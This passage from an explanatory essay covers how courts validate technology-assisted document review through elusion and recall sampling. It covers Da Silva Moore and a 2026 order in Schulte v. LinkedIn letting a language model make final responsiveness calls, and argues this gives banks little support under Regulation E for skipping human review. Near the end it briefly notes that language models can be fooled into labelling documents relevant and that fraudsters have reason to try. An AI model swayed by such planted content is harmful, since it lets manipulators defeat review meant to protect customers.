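The share of discarded documents that are relevant is called *elusion*, and it can be low even when the software misses most of the relevant documents. Suppose 30,000 of the three million emails are relevant and the software discards 2.95 million. Elusion is 0.2% if 6,000 of the discarded emails are relevant, and still only 0.8% if 24,000 are. Lawyers therefore also estimate *recall*, the share of all relevant documents that the review finds, which is 80% in the first case and 20% in the second.

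Evidence that human searching had poor recall helped persuade Peck. In a 1985 study by Blair and Maron, experienced searchers looked through 40,000 documents about a train accident and believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones, but on average they had found 20%. Peck also cited research by Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, in which two computer systems agreed with an earlier human review at least as well as a second team of people did. Grossman and Cormack found that technology-assisted review could be more accurate than having people read every document, with people reading only 1.9% of the documents on average. These comparisons are old, and the standard in Roitblat's study was itself a human review, on a task where reviewers agreed with each other only 70–75% of the time. Grossman and Cormack also cautioned that some systems are better than others.

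The plaintiffs objected that nobody had set a limit on how many relevant documents could turn up in the final sample before the method counted as a failure. Peck preferred to wait for the results, since one crucial email might require retraining the software while several repetitive ones might not matter. Waiting is reasonable when a judge is supervising and the other side can see the sample. A bank auditing itself has neither check, so it has a greater need to set the limit in advance.

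### When a language model makes the final call

Courts have begun to apply the same approach to language models. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* describes a June 2026 order in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust case. LinkedIn planned to have a language model decide which of 204,444 documents were responsive to the plaintiffs' requests. The model worked from written instructions rather than labelled examples. People would check samples of both the documents it accepted and those it rejected.

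The plaintiffs asked for error rates, the number of human reviewers and estimates of elusion, the share of discarded documents that were actually relevant. Judge Beeler refused because the agreed protocol required LinkedIn only to disclose that it was using an automated review tool, and the plaintiffs hadn't identified a specific gap in LinkedIn's production. But only LinkedIn had the data needed to measure elusion, so the plaintiffs had to find evidence of missing documents without seeing what the model had discarded. The plaintiffs in *Da Silva Moore* would have seen a sample of the discarded documents.

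An analysis for the law firm DLA Piper (2026), co-written by retired judge Peck, notes that measures such as elusion and recall remain important even if a party needn't disclose them. The New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026) likewise attributes LinkedIn's success to its process, including sampling and validation, rather than to the tool. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the plaintiffs never challenged the model's authority to make the final decisions. In December 2025, a British tribunal was more cautious, accepting AI that assists human review under rigorous checks.

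Language models also have their own weakness, described in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025). A fraudster writing to a bank has a strong reason to try to influence the software that sorts the messages, whereas most old emails weren't written with that aim.

Document review is a good example of how to check a machine's decisions, but it gives a bank or agency only limited legal support for skipping human review. ComplexDiscovery points out that the discovery rules never required lawyers to read every document. They require a reasonable inquiry, and a search can be reasonable even if it misses some relevant emails, particularly when others contain the same information. Regulation E, however, requires a bank to reasonably investigate each customer's claim before denying it. A sample of 299 other customers' denials with no errors is good evidence about the system,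 but it doesn't show that anyone investigated a particular customer's claim.
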